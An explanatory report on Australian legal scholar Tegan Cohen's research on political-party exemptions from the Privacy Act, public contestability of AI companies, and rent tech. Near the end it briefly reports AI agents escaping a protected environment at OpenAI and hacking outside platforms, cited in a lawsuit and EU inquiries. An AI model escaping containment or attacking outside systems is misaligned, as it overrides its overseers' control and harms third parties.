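# Tegan Cohen: legal career and research on voter privacy, AI governance and housing technology

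## Who is Tegan Cohen, and what path led from legal practice to research?

Tegan Cohen is an Australian legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. Her research covers how political parties use voter data, how the public can challenge the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and how software is affecting the rental housing market. Before entering academia, she spent nine years as a technology, telecommunications and privacy lawyer. She finished a doctorate on voter privacy in 2023.

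Cohen's work on voters starts from a gap in Australian law. The federal Privacy Act 1988 (Cth) governs how government agencies and many private organisations handle personal information. Cohen (2021) explains in *The Political Exemption* that the Act does not bind registered political parties at all, and that current politicians are exempt for anything they do in connection with elections and other parts of the political process. A party can therefore compile records on voters without most of the duties that a bank or an airline owes its customers. Cohen studies data-driven campaigning, in which campaigns collect and analyse data about voters to decide whom to contact and what to say to them.

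Cohen's second subject is AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how companies develop and release AI systems. She is particularly concerned with the "democratisation" of that governance through legal rights to take part in decisions and to contest them, according to *Dr Tegan Cohen*, her profile on the website of ADM+S, a research centre she belongs to. Her housing research deals with rent tech, software used in renting homes, such as tools that collect, sort or score tenants' applications. In *Automating housing (in)justice*, a post for a University of Ottawa blog series, she asks what standards the human right to adequate housing implies for such tools.

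These subjects belong to different branches of law, and few scholars write on all of them. An interest in groups connects Cohen's work on them. The biography attached to the Ottawa post mentions the possibilities of "collective rights and action" for shaping a fairer future with AI. A single voter, internet user or rental applicant can seldom do much against a party, a technology company or a landlord, and Cohen repeatedly considers what such people could do together if the law gave them the means.

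### Law degrees, the public service and practice

Cohen graduated from the Australian National University in Canberra in 2009 with a Bachelor of Laws with first-class honours and a Bachelor of Arts, majoring in international relations and English literature, according to her QUT staff profile. She holds a Graduate Diploma in Legal Practice from Griffith University, a practical qualification for people who intend to work as lawyers.

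After her degrees, she first worked in the federal public service, including a period at the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. There she worked on multilateral engagement, meaning Australia's dealings with many states at once. The Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), the jurisdiction around Canberra, admitted her as a lawyer in 2010.

Tegan Cohen practised law for nine years in Sydney, Canberra and London, according to *Dr Tegan Cohen*, a profile on the website of Law, Technology and Humans, the journal she helps to edit. QUT does not mention Canberra, but says she began as a lawyer and rose to senior associate, a rank below partner, at unnamed "top-tier and magic circle" firms. These are trade labels for the leading commercial firms of Australia and London respectively. She specialised in major technology transactions, intellectual property and data privacy.

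Neither profile gives a reason for Cohen's move to a university, but the subject matter carried over. A privacy lawyer at a commercial firm advises clients on what the law lets them do with personal information, and Cohen's first article on voters applies the same skill to exemptions from that law. She goes through the exemptions provision by provision and separates the four kinds of people and organisations that benefit, since each gets a different degree of immunity. She also finds similar exemptions, worded differently, in two related statutes, on spam and on telemarketing calls. Nine years of practice would have made this kind of close statutory reading routine.

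### The doctorate at QUT

Cohen completed her doctorate in July 2023, but the profiles do not say when she began it. Nine years of practice after her admission in 2010 would run to about 2019. She was a PhD candidate in the QUT School of Law by May 2021, when the *University of New South Wales Law Journal* released *The Political Exemption* in advance of print. The article had already gone through several drafts and three anonymous reviewers, which takes months at least. She probably started the doctorate in 2019 or 2020, though she could have started earlier if she enrolled part-time while still practising.

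An Australian Government Research Training Program Scholarship, which supports research students, funded at least part of the work. The topic was drawing public attention in those years. In the same article, Cohen cites the inquiries many governments opened after revelations about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had exploited Facebook users' data. She also cites Australian cases, including unsolicited mass text messages from the United Australia Party during the 2019 federal campaign and a state-sponsored attack on Parliament House servers.

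The thesis is called *The datafied polity: voter privacy in the age of data-driven political campaigning*. A datafied polity is a political community whose members' behaviour and opinions have become data for others to analyse. According to ADM+S's summary, the thesis examines what voter privacy is, how Australian law protects it and how the law should change. Its central claim is that voters' privacy is a collective interest as well as an individual one.

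In 2024 the thesis won QUT's Outstanding Doctoral Thesis Award. According to ADM+S's *Dr Tegan Cohen wins prestigious Outstanding Doctoral Thesis Award at QUT* (2024), the award goes each year to the top five per cent of the university's doctoral students, in the year after they graduate. Examiners, who have read the theses closely, make the nominations. Faculty committees then review them, and the university's Research Degrees Committee makes the final decision. QUT compares each thesis with its other theses from every discipline, not with other work on privacy law.

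Cohen is Wiradjuri, a member of an Aboriginal people of what is now New South Wales. QUT reported the award together with those of two other Indigenous Australian graduates, Katrina Wruck and Ali Drummond. Wruck's thesis was on turning a waste rock material into a laundry detergent ingredient, and Drummond's was on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health education in nursing. These subjects suggest how varied the competing theses were.

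### Supervisors who became co-authors

Three QUT academics supervised the thesis: Nicolas Suzor, Kylie Pappalardo and Mark Burdon. Cohen has since published with two of them.

Burdon works on privacy, information privacy law and the regulation of information security. According to QUT, Burdon is particularly interested in the "sensorisation" of everyday devices and infrastructure, meaning the spread of sensors that collect data about the people nearby. Burdon's book on the subject is *Digital Data Collection and Information Privacy Law*, and more recent research covers smart homes, including the commercial use of their sensor data and the reporting of domestic violence. Burdon and Cohen's 2021 article is part of this work on technology in the home. *The Political Exemption*, which Cohen wrote the same year, relies on Burdon's book for the point that Australian privacy principles try to balance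 individual privacy against the interests served by a free flow of information.

Suzor is a professor at QUT and holds a Future Fellowship, a research grant from the Australian Research Council (ARC). Cohen's postdoctoral position was partly on that fellowship, according to QUT's *DMRC doctoral graduate received Outstanding Doctoral Thesis Award*. In 2024 the two published an article on how the public can contest decisions about AI.

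Both men had commented on drafts of *The Political Exemption*, and Cohen thanks them in its first footnote. Her early academic network was small, then, and centred on a single law school. This is fairly common for a scholar a few years past the doctorate, but it means her co-authors are not outside judges of her work.

### Posts since 2023

After her doctorate, Cohen stayed at QUT, in the School of Law. She also joined the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), where researchers from several Australian universities study the use of software to make decisions or help people make them. The centre's main funder is the Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal agency that supports large, multi-year collaborations as Centres of Excellence. Cohen is also a member of QUT's Digital Media Research Centre.

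Her job title varies from page to page, partly because the pages date from different times. In September 2024 ADM+S called her a postdoctoral research fellow. SBS News used the same title when it interviewed her about the political exemptions for *Politicians, Privacy, and You*, a broadcast report from the weeks before the 2025 federal election. Her profile at Law, Technology and Humans calls her "Research Fellow and Lecturer" and names her as deputy editor. Law, Technology and Humans (2025) welcomed her to that role on 8 September 2025, so the profile in its present form probably dates from that month or later. QUT's undated staff profile lists her as both Postdoctoral Research Fellow and Lecturer. The lectureship looks like the newer position, and "Research Fellow and Lecturer" is the most recent title that can be dated.

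The other discrepancy, over Cohen's status at ADM+S, matters less. Cohen is listed as an affiliate by ADM+S, the biography in the Ottawa post, and *Tegan Cohen*, an author page at Internet Policy Review, the journal that published the article with Suzor. The centre's 2024 news item and the profile at *Law, Technology and Humans* use "member". One term does not replace the other over time, so the difference probably does not reflect a change of status. "Affiliate" is likely the formal category and "member" a looser description.

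Cohen has taught four undergraduate units at QUT. *Intellectual Property Law* and *Innovation and Intellectual Property Law* cover one of her specialities in legal practice. *Regulating the Internet* and *Data, Privacy and Ethics* are closer to her research.

Cohen is deputy editor of *Law, Technology and Humans*, a journal also based at QUT. The university's School of Law and Humans Technology Law Centre support it, and Kieran Tranter is chief editor. It is a "diamond" open access journal, which charges neither readers nor authors. Its issue of 17 November 2026 included an editorial by Tranter, Tracy Creagh and Karen Crawley about an influx of low-quality, machine-generated submissions.

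In November 2025, the journal Law, Technology and Humans called for papers on housing, technology and the law, on the premise that AI and digital platforms are changing how people finance, build, manage and find homes. Cohen and the University of Melbourne's Lina Przhedetsky are the contacts for the call, and the suggested topics include the human right to adequate housing, which is central to Cohen's own project. By then, an international committee had selected Cohen's paper on rent tech for the second Global AI & Regulation Emerging Scholars Workshop. The Ottawa post grew out of Cohen's presentation there.

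### Main publications

- **2021:** *The Political Exemption: A Justifiable Invasion of Privacy in the Political Sphere?*, in the *University of New South Wales Law Journal*.
- **2021:** an article with Mark Burdon on technology in the home.
- **2023:** *The datafied polity*, the doctoral thesis. A separate article, *Conceptualising Voter Privacy in the Age of Data-Driven Political Campaigning*, has an abstract that closely follows the summary of the thesis.
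- **2024:** *Contesting the Public Interest in AI Governance*, with Nicolas Suzor, in *Internet Policy Review*.
- **2024 or later:** *Automating housing (in)justice: The promise and limits of 'fair' rent tech*, the post for the University of Ottawa's AI + Society Initiative. It carries no date, but it cites the 2024 article with Suzor.

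## Why does Cohen think voters' privacy matters to democracy?

Cohen thinks voters need some privacy from political campaigns to form opinions, discuss them with other people and judge what politicians tell them. In her view, a campaign that takes that privacy away therefore harms the election as well as the individual. *The Political Exemption* (2021) first set out what Australian law lets politicians do with voter data and examined whether democracy gains from it. Her doctoral thesis and a closely related article then offered a theory of what voter privacy is for.

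### The political exemptions

Parliament made an exception for politics when it extended the Privacy Act to private organisations, in amendments that took effect in late 2001. The then Attorney-General said the exemptions would protect freedom of political communication and help the electoral process, according to SBS News. The Privacy Commissioner objected that political institutions should follow the same rules they ask others to follow.

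Cohen distinguishes four groups that benefit:

| Group | How far the exemption goes |
|---|---|
| Registered political parties | The whole Act |
| Political representatives, meaning sitting members of local councils and of state, territory and federal parliaments | Anything they do in connection with an election, a referendum or their part in "another aspect of the political process" |
| Contractors of parties and representatives, and their subcontractors | Work under the contract for those same purposes |
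| Volunteers for registered parties | Unpaid work for those purposes, with the party's authority |

The Privacy Act gives no political exemption to independent candidates who do not yet hold a seat, although SBS News describes the exemption as covering candidates in general. That description is roughly true of the telemarketing law.

An organisation covered by the Act must publish a privacy policy and, when it collects people's information, tell them who it is and why it wants the information. It needs consent to collect "sensitive information", which includes health, criminal record, race, religion and political opinion. It can reuse information for a second purpose only within limits. People can opt out of its direct marketing, see the records it holds about them and ask for corrections. It must keep those records accurate and secure, and the privacy regulator can act if it doesn't. A registered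 party has none of these duties, and the other three groups are exempt whenever they act for a political purpose.

In March 2020 the regulator sued Facebook after reports that Cambridge Analytica had accessed data on more than 300,000 Australian residents. Cohen thinks the regulator probably could not have brought the case if an Australian political party had hired the companies to harvest the data.

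Her main example is a hypothetical childcare centre that collects details from new parents so that it can look after their children. The Act applies to the centre, which has to tell the parents what the information is for. Later, a political party hires a data firm to gather information on voters, and the firm signs a contract with the centre for access to its database. This makes the firm a contractor of the party and the centre a subcontractor. Normally the centre would need the parents' consent, or a new purpose that was directly related to childcare and that they would reasonably expect, but as a subcontractor it is exempt from this requirement. The party can then use what the parents told the centre in messages to them, and they have no legal right to learn where it got the information. If the firm gathers data from many suppliers, a single deal can bring thousands of organisations under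 the exemption.

### The case against the exemptions

Cohen begins with fair competition. She sorts the people and organisations involved in data-driven campaigning into seven types and checks each against the whole Act, because it has other gaps too. The Act usually doesn't cover individual activists, since it excludes what a person does outside a business. It also exempts many firms with a yearly turnover of A$3 million or less, though not those that trade in personal information without consent. It doesn't apply to foreign governments. But independents without a seat and many advocacy groups have duties under the Act that parties and sitting members do not.

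Those duties most affect two techniques, predictive modelling and microtargeting. Predictive modelling estimates things a voter has never disclosed. Microtargeting uses detailed profiles to divide voters into narrow groups and sends each group a tailored message. Parties and sitting members can use both techniques with fewer restrictions than their rivals.

Cohen accepts that the public gains when parties and members can communicate widely. Parties choose candidates and turn many opinions into policy, and members help their constituents. Even if other campaigners don't do these jobs, she finds no connection between the jobs and permission to ignore opt-out requests or leave voters' records open to attack. She also cites *Unions NSW v New South Wales* (2019), in which three High Court judges wrote that standing for election gives nobody a privileged position in the contest for votes.

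Cohen opposes giving independents the same exemption, even though it would make the contest more equal, because more people would lose privacy and the exemption is already too broad. It covers anything a member does "in connection with" a political process, which courts interpret broadly. A member could take details from a constituent's complaint or a survey on local services and use them in the next election campaign.

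Even selling the data may be lawful. In 2000 a parliamentary committee asked the government to clarify that the exemptions do not permit sales to bodies they don't cover, but the government declined. Cohen infers that a member could sell voter profiles to a campaign group or a media organisation, though she gives no example of this happening. Electoral law forbids the sale of data from the electoral roll, but the Australian Electoral Commission warned that roll data might no longer legally count as such after being repeatedly merged with other data.

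The remaining harms concern what voters see. A party's television advertisement reaches everyone, so opponents and journalists can challenge it in public. A microtargeted advertisement on social media may be a "dark post", visible only to the audience the campaign selected, and each recipient has to judge it alone. Campaigns can also leave people out. Cohen calls this "political redlining", a term she borrows from the scholar Philip Howard, who adapted it from banks' practice of drawing lines around districts where they would not lend. She imagines a member who collects data on constituents' race and religion to ignore certain groups. The exemption would cover this too, although its purpose is to help politicians communicate with voters.

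Finally, voters find it harder to weigh a message when they do not know why it reached them. The problem grows when a party asks supporters or paid influencers to pass on its messages, since the audience may mistake the messages for independent opinion. Cohen contrasts this with *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1997), in which the High Court explained that the Constitution protects political communication so that electors can make a "free and informed choice". Politicians rely on that freedom to defend the exemptions, but it is also a reason to doubt the exemptions if they leave voters less informed.

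### Privacy as something voters share

Cohen's thesis and *Conceptualising Voter Privacy in the Age of Data-Driven Political Campaigning* are about why voter privacy matters, while the 2021 article is mostly about what the law permits. The *Conceptualising Voter Privacy* article is in volume 50(2), from 2024, according to Monash University's journal contents page, *Volume 50 (2024)*.

In *Conceptualising Voter Privacy in the Age of Data-Driven Political Campaigning*, Cohen argues that the standard account of political privacy explains too little of what is at stake in modern campaigns. Privacy theory and law have usually treated political privacy as protection for individuals against pressure to conform and against surveillance that would frighten them into silence, with the secret ballot as a familiar example. Cohen does not reject this idea, and in her interview with SBS News she pointed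 to governments that use surveillance to suppress dissent. But a parent who receives an advertisement shaped by childcare records has not been silenced and may not even notice the targeting, so it is hard to say on this account what the parent has lost.

Cohen adds that people make democratic decisions partly together. They work with others to form their preferences and loyalties, produce and pass on ideas, and examine politicians' claims. She argues that privacy supports all of this, and that data-driven campaigning disrupts it by reducing voters' privacy. On this account, a dark post also harms voters who don't receive it, because they lose the chance to hear its claim and answer it.

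The theory changes how a lawmaker would weigh the exemptions. At the end of the 2021 article, Cohen complained that policy debates treat privacy as an individual's interest and set it against the public's interest in a working democracy. The public interest usually outweighs one person's preference. If voter privacy is itself part of a working democracy, lawmakers are choosing between two public goods, and a general appeal to free political communication no longer settles the choice. According to ADM+S, Cohen's thesis research found the older view of privacy as an individual interest throughout Australian constitutional, common and statute law, and Cohen proposes reforms that treat voter privacy as a collective interest.

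Such reforms would have to go beyond consent. A campaign can use data from people who agreed to share it to predict the traits of people who refused, so refusing does not protect the voter who refuses, let alone the electorate. A collective account therefore fits better with duties that organisations owe regardless of individual consent. Cohen has backed one such duty, a requirement that organisations handle data in a way that is "fair and reasonable". She told SBS News that it is important because organisations "can't contract out of that obligation".

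The theory also includes the factual claim that these practices disrupt how voters think and argue together. Conceptual work can explain how that might happen, but cannot show how often or how severely it does.

### The parties' defence and the limits of repeal

Australia's two major parties have long defended the exemptions as necessary for political communication and the democratic process. Cohen agrees that parties need some information about voters, both to reach them and to learn what they want, but she argues that the Act would still allow most of this. Parties could still collect voter information openly, keep large databases if they took reasonable steps to secure them, and reuse information for related purposes that voters would expect. They would have more trouble targeting people by sensitive traits or contacting people who had opted out.

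The defence can also be made on constitutional grounds. If applying the Act to parties would breach the implied freedom of political communication, Parliament could not simply repeal the exemptions. Cohen does not argue this point afresh but relies on a 2020 chapter by the legal scholars Moira Paterson and Normann Witzleb. By her account, they concluded in light of recent cases that applying the Act in its existing form was highly unlikely to burden the freedom unconstitutionally, and she finds this convincing. Their conclusion concerned the Act as it then stood, so a much stricter Act would need a new assessment.

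Cohen criticises the exemptions but does not think repealing them would be enough. The Act is meant to balance individual privacy against commercial interests and was not designed for elections. Its notices and consent forms already work poorly for complex data processing. She also warns against rules that cover only paid advertising, because campaigns could spread messages through supporters' social networks instead.

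Cohen also says part of the Act would be impractical for politics. The Act treats political opinion as sensitive information, so a canvasser would need consent to note down which party a household supported. Yet earlier in the article she sees no good reason for parties to target voters on sensitive grounds without consent. The two positions are consistent if the law relaxes the consent rule for political opinions and keeps it for traits such as race, religion and health, though the article does not spell out such a rule.

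### What Australian campaigns do with data

Cohen's account of the harm assumes that campaigns actually use these techniques. Ridout (2024), in *Political Advertising and Data-Driven Campaigning in Australia*, tested a similar assumption by interviewing 15 campaign practitioners between March and August 2023. Four reported true microtargeting, in which a statistical model scores individual voters on how open they are to persuasion. Three of those four thought it worthwhile for a campaign with enough money.

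Many of the others would not target narrowly even if they had the money. Narrow audiences cost more per view, and one consultant thought broader targeting could achieve "80 percent of the impact with 20 percent of the cost". Some preferred to repeat one simple message to everybody. Narrow targeting had also become harder because Apple has required apps since 2021 to ask iPhone users before tracking them. One interviewee said Labor produced at least 1,000 versions of its digital advertisements for the 2019 federal election and perhaps a few hundred in 2022. The interviewee called the 2019 effort "technological fetishization". A 2023 article in The Conversation quotes the same remark and suggests that fears of data-driven manipulation in Australia may prove "more hype than reality".

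Not every campaign retreated. A campaigner on the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament expected their campaign to have between 5,000 and 10,000 versions of its advertisements. The sample also has weaknesses, since ten of the 15 people in it had worked for Labor and only two for the Liberals, and Ridout felt that one agency employee was giving a sales pitch. The study covers only online advertising, which leaves out most of what parties do with their databases, and it does not measure effects on voters.

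Two consultants who worked for "Teal" independents in 2022, mostly centrist candidates who campaigned on climate change, both described highly sophisticated data operations. One campaign built a model of the electorate from commercial data and psychological profiles, and its candidate beat a sitting Liberal. Ridout concludes that a candidate with money can buy such a campaign from a marketing agency without any party's backing. The legal advantage behind Cohen's point about unequal competition is real, but money may matter more. The finding also supports her argument, however. On her reading of the Act, a new independent has no political exemption. If such a candidate can run a campaign like this, the major parties could probably manage under the Act too. The interviews do not cover whether these campaigns complied with it.

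Cohen's concerns about security and secrecy are stronger, because they do not depend on whether microtargeting wins votes. Thorpe (2025), in *Political party exemptions from the Privacy Act*, gives recent examples on behalf of Digital Rights Watch, which campaigns to repeal the exemptions. Labor's voter database gives people a "persuadability score". In April 2025, people who tried to unsubscribe from Liberal Party emails reached a form that already showed their names and birthdays, along with empty fields with labels such as "Predicted Chinese" and "Predicted Jewish". In the same year, a ransomware attack on a server belonging to Trumpet of Patriots, a party backed by the businessman Clive Palmer, compromised voters' banking records and employment histories. The party said it was "impracticable to notify individuals", and the exemption meant it did not have to notify them.

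### Political texts and the state of reform

Trumpet of Patriots also sent many of the unsolicited texts that annoyed voters during the 2025 federal campaign. In *Why are political parties allowed to send spam texts?*, a commentary from 29 April that year, Cohen explained that the texts were legal because the laws on spam and telemarketing do not restrict messages about election policies. A campaign only has to say who authorised the message.

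Cohen treats the texts as a visible sign of a wider problem. The exemptions hide where campaigns get their data, and generative AI makes misleading messages cheaper to produce in bulk. Cohen responds to the claim that the exemptions protect political speech by arguing that the constitutional freedom does not guarantee speakers "a captive audience". According to the commentary's disclosure statement, she has volunteered for the Australian Greens, among other groups. The reforms she supports would also bind the Greens, because they are a registered party.

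Public opinion appears to support her view. The privacy regulator's 2023 survey found that nearly three-quarters of Australians wrongly believed that parties and political representatives had to comply with the Privacy Act, according to SBS News' *The 24-year-old rule that lets politicians use your data however they want*. Eighty-two per cent thought that parties and representatives should have to comply. That figure measures support for a general requirement, and people might answer differently if asked about particular uses of data.

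Parliament has had several chances to repeal or narrow the exemptions. In 2006, Senator Natasha Stott Despoja introduced a repeal bill, which lapsed. The Australian Law Reform Commission later recommended that Parliament revise or remove the exemptions. By Cohen's account, the Attorney-General's Department proposed narrowing them in 2022. Parties and representatives would have to be more open about their data, let voters unsubscribe from targeted advertisements, stop targeting voters based on sensitive information, and handle data fairly and reasonably. SBS News reports that the department recommended removing the exemptions, but narrowing seems more likely because Cohen lists specific conditions. She welcomed the proposal but thought its biggest obstacle was probably a lack of support from both major parties. The proposal concerned only the Privacy Act, so it apparently would not have changed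 the rules on political spam and telemarketing.

On 31 August 2026 the government released a draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill. Ford called it a major step in updating the law in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*. The bill includes the fair and reasonable test that Cohen favours and a right to have personal information erased, according to the Attorney-General's portfolio's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026). The minister's release describes the test as a limit on companies. Consultation closed on 18 September, and the government is still considering the bill. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation page, *Privacy Reform*, doesn't mention the political exemptions. If those exemptions remain unchanged, registered parties will stay outside the whole Act, including the new test.

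## How does Cohen think the public should be able to challenge AI companies?

Cohen wants organised groups outside an AI company to be able to dispute its decisions and get a real response. She developed the idea with Nicolas Suzor, one of her doctoral supervisors. As in her work on voters, she is concerned with interests that people share and cannot easily defend on their own.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, begin with leading AI companies' promise to develop the technology in the public interest. People rarely object to that aim, or to related values such as fairness, but they disagree on specific questions, such as what a chatbot should refuse to write or whether AI may try to persuade voters. Each side can claim that the public interest supports its position. A lot therefore depends on who makes the rules, who settles disputes about them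 and how those people answer for their choices.

Cohen and Suzor are concerned with institutions, whereas engineers often use "alignment" to mean training a model to behave as its developers intend. The institutional problem would remain even if a model followed its developer's rules perfectly, because somebody has to choose the rules.

### Why polls and citizen panels are not enough

Technology companies have polled users on set questions and tested which of two chatbot answers people prefer. These methods identify what most people want, but a majority can overlook a threat that falls mainly on a minority. For example, nearly everyone has an interest in being free from harassment, but most people may not recognise a form of harassment that only one marginalised group experiences. Some companies have looked to quadratic voting, which gives more weight to strongly held preferences. Cohen and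 Suzor argue that it does not restrain a majority that strongly opposes equal treatment.

Other companies have tried deliberation, in which participants discuss a question, give reasons and look for agreement. Meta piloted citizen assemblies. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a "constitution", a written set of principles for the behaviour of its chatbot Claude.

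Cohen and Suzor see two main risks in exercises that a company runs itself. First, the participants may not represent everyone with a stake. A panel of Americans cannot speak for users elsewhere, and the people with a stake in a general-purpose model keep changing as new uses appear. Second, the company sets the agenda, so it can leave out questions that threaten its commercial plans, and it decides afterwards which recommendations are feasible. Cohen and Suzor cite interview research that found AI labs tend to choose which problems to work on before asking the public for quick input on narrow matters.

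These are general risks, and the article does not show how far Anthropic's exercise suffered from them. Cohen and Suzor credit Anthropic with looking for technical ways to widen participation. They want people to be able to object through some channel the company does not control, but they do not want to abolish polls or panels.

### What public contestability means

They call this public contestability. A system of governance is publicly contestable if outside groups can challenge decisions and the system responds when they do. The "public" includes any person or group outside the company that is affected by its products, depends on them or has an interest in them.

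Contestability has two roots in democratic theory. The political scientist Robert Dahl used it to measure how much opposition officeholders face. The philosopher Philip Pettit focused on how citizens can use courts or ombudsmen, outside elections, to challenge decisions they think do not serve the public interest. In both versions, the prospect of a challenge gives powerful people a reason to listen. Pettit's version suits companies better, because the public cannot vote out a chief executive.

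Cohen and Suzor think any system for challenging AI companies requires groups that can organise, divided power, and information that the company does not control. They do not think every decision should be open to everyone. A model that evaluates people needs different arrangements from one that generates pictures.

### Helping groups to organise

Most existing ways to challenge an automated decision serve one person at a time. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions about them, and some platforms let users appeal when moderators remove a post. Many people lack the time or money to use these procedures, and a successful appeal may change one result without changing the system that produced it.

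A class action, which combines many people's similar claims in one case, can spread the cost. But the claimants need an existing legal ground, which a new kind of harm may not fit, and they must prove the company was responsible. In some jurisdictions they must also show a concrete injury, so they cannot sue to prevent a hypothetical harm. Courts may insist on assessing each person's loss separately, and low expected damages discourage lawyers from taking these cases. Companies can also ban class actions in their terms of use, as OpenAI did in its January 2024 terms, though not in its terms for the European Union (EU).

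Cohen and Suzor want groups to have a formal role when companies and lawmakers set the rules, and later in audits and enforcement. One of their options is the data cooperative, an organisation that would negotiate with AI developers on behalf of people whose data the developers want. Its members could jointly set conditions on how a developer uses their data. If the cooperative failed to enforce the contract, the law could let affected members bring a claim themselves.

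They also want groups to have several channels for applying pressure, so that each can add to the others. Their example is robodebt, an automated Australian government scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. Complaints to the department, social media campaigns, a whistleblower, press coverage and class actions all helped to expose it, along with an ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission. The example is less encouraging for people challenging a private company, because robodebt was a government programme that public watchdogs already had authority to investigate.

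### A lawsuit that tests the first condition

A lawsuit filed two years after Cohen and Suzor's article shows how these obstacles work in practice, though they did not make this comparison. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

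The groups' first obstacle is finding a legal ground to sue. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains. Neither ground specifies how capable a model may be, so the judge would have to derive a limit from general principles. Cohen and Suzor had already warned that making it easier for groups to sue would achieve little unless the law also set limits on AI that a court could enforce.

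*Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that the groups say they were injured because advances in AI forced them to move resources away from planned work. This lets them claim a harm that has already happened, even though much of their case concerns future catastrophes. The court may not accept this argument.

The groups are suing in their own names, so a ban on class actions in a chatbot's terms of use probably does not affect them. They are asking for a court order, so they do not need to calculate each person's loss, but there is also no large payout to attract lawyers.

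State governments have brought related cases. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal. Eight other states sued the company in October. This sequence fits Cohen and Suzor's view that a company is more likely to respond when it faces pressure from several directions. It does not prove that Florida's request caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with a serious security incident from July.

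### Dividing power over a company

Cohen and Suzor draw the second condition from the separation of powers between a legislature, a government and courts. One purpose of separation is to stop anyone from gaining too much power. They also value it for breaking decisions into stages, because people at each stage have to explain themselves to the others.

Their main example is OpenAI, where a nonprofit board oversaw a profit-making company to put the public mission first. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left.

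Cohen and Suzor point out that the board did not give clear and persuasive reasons at the time, which made its decision look arbitrary. They argue that a body that can simply veto another's decisions or remove its leaders has no formal incentive to explain itself. The episode also shows that outside pressure does not always favour the public, since the people who successfully contested the decision were employees and financial partners, whom the company needed.

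They propose many partly independent people and bodies that check one another, rather than one powerful guardian. Each would have enough independence to do its job but would remain open to scrutiny. They give an example from the drug industry, where the chief executive has to sign off if a production manager wants to overrule a failed quality test. At an AI company, the checks could come from safety auditors, ethics boards and engineers with professional duties. Government customers could add more by writing public commitments into their contracts and enforcing them.

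Such people need protection from dismissal. Google closed an AI ethics board in 2019 after employees objected to some of its members. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned en masse after the company failed to consult them about Taser-equipped drones for schools. Cohen and Suzor suggest requiring some of these positions by law, letting shareholders or independent committees fill them, and protecting whistleblowers. They also want rules against conflicts of interest, so that people are not responsible for checking themselves.

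### OpenAI and Anthropic since the article

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a year after the article appeared. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. The Foundation has considerable formal power. One of its committees can halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. Bracy (2026), another critic, writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share would let the Foundation keep control of the company's board even if it sold its 26 per cent stake.

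However, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, the OpenAI Foundation says. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation had to add one director from outside the company's board within a year.

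This separation is weak by the standards of the 2024 article. Strict separation of powers bars members of one branch from sitting in another, but here nine people sit in both and would have to check themselves. The Foundation also still relies on vetoes and its power over appointments, and Cohen and Suzor thought this kind of arrangement gave a board too little reason to explain itself.

Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, divides power differently. According to Stokel-Walker, its founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. The public does not choose either of them.

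### Information the company does not control

Groups cannot challenge a decision effectively if everything they know about it comes from the company. Even honest disclosure can steer people's attention. Cohen and Suzor cite evidence that the design of platforms' political ad archives influenced what journalists covered during elections.

They accept that outsiders will always rely on some of a company's own records, as financial auditors do, and suggest three ways to make the result more trustworthy:

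- **Independent auditors.** A firm that audits an AI company should not sell it other services, and companies should change auditors from time to time. Audit reports should normally be public, so that others can check the methods as well as the findings.
- **Public incident reports.** Users could report harmful outputs to a shared database. This would reveal patterns that companies miss or do not disclose, and help people with the same problem to find each other. Turkopticon, a website where workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk review the people who give them tasks, already does something similar.
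- **Access rights.** People could request information from companies on public interest grounds, as they can from governments under freedom of information laws. The EU already gives researchers conditional access to data from large platforms.

The case for incident reports became stronger in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opens the nonprofits' lawsuit. If that is right, a duty to report incidents would not have been enough in the first few days, because OpenAI did not yet know about this one.

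Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act without having to rely on what companies volunteer. It can also restrict the models' sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission's AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, though lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

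These powers meet only part of the third condition. Cohen and Suzor did not want companies or regulators to control the information that others use to judge them. The Commission's inspections help outside groups only if it publishes its findings or acts on them.

### How well the proposal answers its critics

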